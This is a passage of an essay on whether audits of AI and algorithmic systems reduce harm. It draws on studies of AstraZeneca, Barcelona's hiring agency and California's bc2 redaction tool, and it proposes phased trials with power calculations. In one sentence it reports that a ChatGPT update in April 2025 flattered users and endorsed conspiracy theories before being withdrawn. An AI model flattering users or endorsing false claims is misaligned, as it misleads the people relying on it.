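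It is also uncertain whether fairer access to care programs keeps patients out of hospital. *Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein et al., 2020) randomly assigned 800 patients with complex needs in Camden, New Jersey, to an intensive support program or ordinary care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of those in the program and 61.7% of the others were readmitted to hospital. Other programs may work better, but fairer access to one like this would have done little to prevent readmissions.

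### What an audit of procedures can change

Raji and Buolamwini tested products from the outside, but an ethics audit inside a company may never test a product. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for a year as it prepared for and underwent an audit against its own AI principles. The outside auditors interviewed staff and read documents about the company's procedures and selected projects, but did not examine any code, datasets or model outputs. One employee remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The audit itself lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one person.

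The AstraZeneca audit had effects before it began. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and departments set up procedures so they would have something to show the auditors. The interviews also exposed problems. AstraZeneca had no full list of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the departments to pick projects to examine closely. In one meeting, an employee could not explain where a system's training data came from because an outside partner held the data. A city that buys its hiring program would have the same difficulty explaining where the training data came from.

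Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the process and did not measure its effect on any AI system. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship through the University of Oxford, as the paper discloses. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, several of whom worked for AstraZeneca, acknowledge in a companion article, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2022), that it is unclear how a company can measure whether such work succeeds. They suggest using measurements mainly to start discussions about ethics. Those discussions may be worth having, but the carers' charity couldn't learn from them whether fewer people were losing out.

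A wider review, *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), found that only some audits led to clear results, such as a redesigned or withdrawn product, a new company policy or a restriction on use. It covered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, as well as audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultancies.

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into discovering possible harms, setting the standard, analysing performance, and communicating the result to people who can act on it. The face analysis auditors put unusual effort into communication, naming the companies and giving them a result they could check. An academic who tests a hiring model and publishes the error rate at a conference may be just as careful but not reach anyone who can fix the product.

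The review can't give a general success rate for audits, partly because it covered mainly computing conferences and so missed much of the work by economists and sociologists. Raji co-wrote both the review and the face analysis re-test.

### Two audits from 2026

Barcelona's public employment agency has the kind of records that most audits lack. Its staff use a commercial program, TalentClue, to search for candidates, then review the results and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each matching a candidate with a vacancy.

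Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men for full-time jobs, a ratio of 0.76. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. The data included no one over 55, although people over 55 made up 15.6% of the local workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

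The agency could not see how TalentClue ranked candidates, and it kept no record of its own staff's search terms, so the audit could not determine whether the program or the staff caused the differences. The data also contained nothing about work experience, so an auditor could have analysed all 497,000 records without discovering a penalty for career gaps.

Disparities can shrink for reasons other than an audit, so an improvement after an audit doesn't prove that the audit worked. Between 2017 and 2022, the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3. No audit caused this change, and Galdón-Clavell found no record of a deliberate intervention. If the city had introduced a yearly audit in 2018, officials could have credited the audit with the fall.

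The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates fell partly because the agency shortlisted a smaller share of all candidates, about 18% in 2017 and 9% in 2022. If women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, that change alone would have halved the gap to about 3.3 percentage points. The rest of the fall could reflect fairer treatment or a change in who applied and for which jobs. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit firm Eticas, concludes that employers need continuous monitoring as well as occasional audits. The Barcelona data support that advice, although Eticas could gain business from it.

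In the other case, developers tested their own product and repaired it. California requires prosecutors to base their initial charging decision on a police report without names, skin colour or explicit mentions of race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) examined bc2, a program they had helped develop that uses a language model to remove these details. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

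The developers tested bc2 on 1,067 police reports. The original version missed at least one detail in 30.0% of them. The misses included abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman and some text in foreign languages. After the developers rewrote its instructions, the share fell to 6.7%, or 3.3% counting only the details that the state requires prosecutors to remove. Walia and colleagues caution that they found the faults and measured the improvement in the same reports, so bc2 may do somewhat worse on new ones.

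The researchers also tested the state's rule by having a computer model compare pairs of cases from the same county, one with a white suspect and one with a suspect of another race, and pick out which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 82% of the time with the full reports, 70% when the researchers removed only the details the state's rule covers, and 63% when they also removed the other clues that bc2 targets, such as addresses and hairstyles. An auditor who only checked compliance with the rule would not have noticed that addresses give away a suspect's race.

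The audit therefore improved a program and exposed a weakness in a policy, but it didn't measure whether prosecutors treated anyone more fairly. Earlier research disagrees on how much race affects charging decisions. Walia and colleagues also worry that prosecutors who can't see a suspect's race may assume that every suspect belongs to the group they usually see, and treat all suspects more harshly. They recently finished a randomised trial of the effect on charging decisions, but they don't report its results.

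### How to test whether audits work

A government that plans to require audits could find out whether they reduce harm by introducing them in phases. Suppose a state has 400 suppliers of hiring software and enough auditors for 100 new suppliers every six months. It could draw lots for the starting dates and compare audited suppliers with those still waiting, so that a general improvement like the one in Barcelona would not be mistaken for an effect of the audits. Every supplier would eventually be audited, and some would have to wait anyway because there are too few auditors to start with all of them at once.

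*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial of this design, which introduced the surgical checklist in random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this change was not statistically significant. The trial is better evidence that the checklist can prevent complications than either the eight-hospital or the Ontario study, though it covered only two hospitals.

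The state would also have to decide what to count. Complaints are easy to collect, and Dai, Raji and colleagues argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2026) that many reports about the same system can reveal problems its makers never thought to test for. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse conspiracy theories, complaints on social media helped prompt the company to withdraw it about a week later. Public incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, so Dai and colleagues consider them suitable only for rough estimates of how often problems occur.

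Complaint counts would be a risky main result for a trial, because an audit might lead a supplier to add a complaints button, and complaints would then rise even if harm fell. The figures from California show how much a count depends on who checks. Prosecutors' offices reported that bc2 had missed something in about 0.7% of reports in 2025, while the developers' stricter test found omissions in 6.7% even after the repair. The developers had picked longer reports that were likely to contain such details, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In a trial, the same outside testers should examine audited and unaudited systems without knowing which are which.

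The number of systems is a more serious obstacle. Suppose 4% of systems have a serious incident each year without audits, and the state hopes audits will reduce this to 2%. The usual formula for the number of systems needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.02. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of this size (80% power). The result is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 systems in each group. The state would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

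| Yearly incidents without audits | Yearly incidents with audits | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | About 1,140 |
| 4% | 3% | About 5,300 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | About 11,700 |

The 70 Dutch government organisations surveyed in 2024 had only 433 AI systems in total. Illinois's law covers a handful of very large developers, too few for a trial of that law to show whether audits prevent catastrophes. A trial would also need more systems if many came from the same supplier, because they would tend to fail together. With ten systems per supplier and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed would rise from 1,140 to about 2,170. The formula is for a simple comparison of two groups. A phased trial needs a somewhat different calculation, but the number of systems would be similar.

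The state would need to study far fewer systems if it measured something more common than serious incidents. Testers could use matched applications to measure how much each hiring program penalises a career gap. Suppose the average penalty without audits is 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 12 points across programs. About 90 programs with audits and 90 without would be enough to detect a fall to 5 points. This would measure unfair treatment, not lost jobs, so the state should also follow real applicants at a few employers to see whether they get hired more often.

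If the trial found no effect, the state would want to know whether the auditors had missed the faults or the suppliers had ignored the findings. Planted flaws can help answer that, as they did in the test of payment security scanners. Software engineers have long used a similar method to estimate how many errors remain in a program. If an auditor finds eight of ten planted flaws and 12 real ones, and the real flaws are about as hard to find, there were probably around 15 real flaws and the auditor missed three. The estimate will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, which is likely when the person planting them thinks of the same harms as the auditor, so a former prisoner or a carer could help design some of them.

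The city could also use planted cases to check its own staff. If a person reviews every rejection, the city could slip in 20 invented applications a month from well-qualified people with career gaps and see how many the reviewers reinstate.

Random repeat checks, which helped make auditors more honest in Gujarat, would show whether the audits in the trial took place as described. If 20 of 200 audit reports were false and the state repeated 40 of the audits at random, the chance of missing every false report would be about 1%, provided the second team could recognise a false report.
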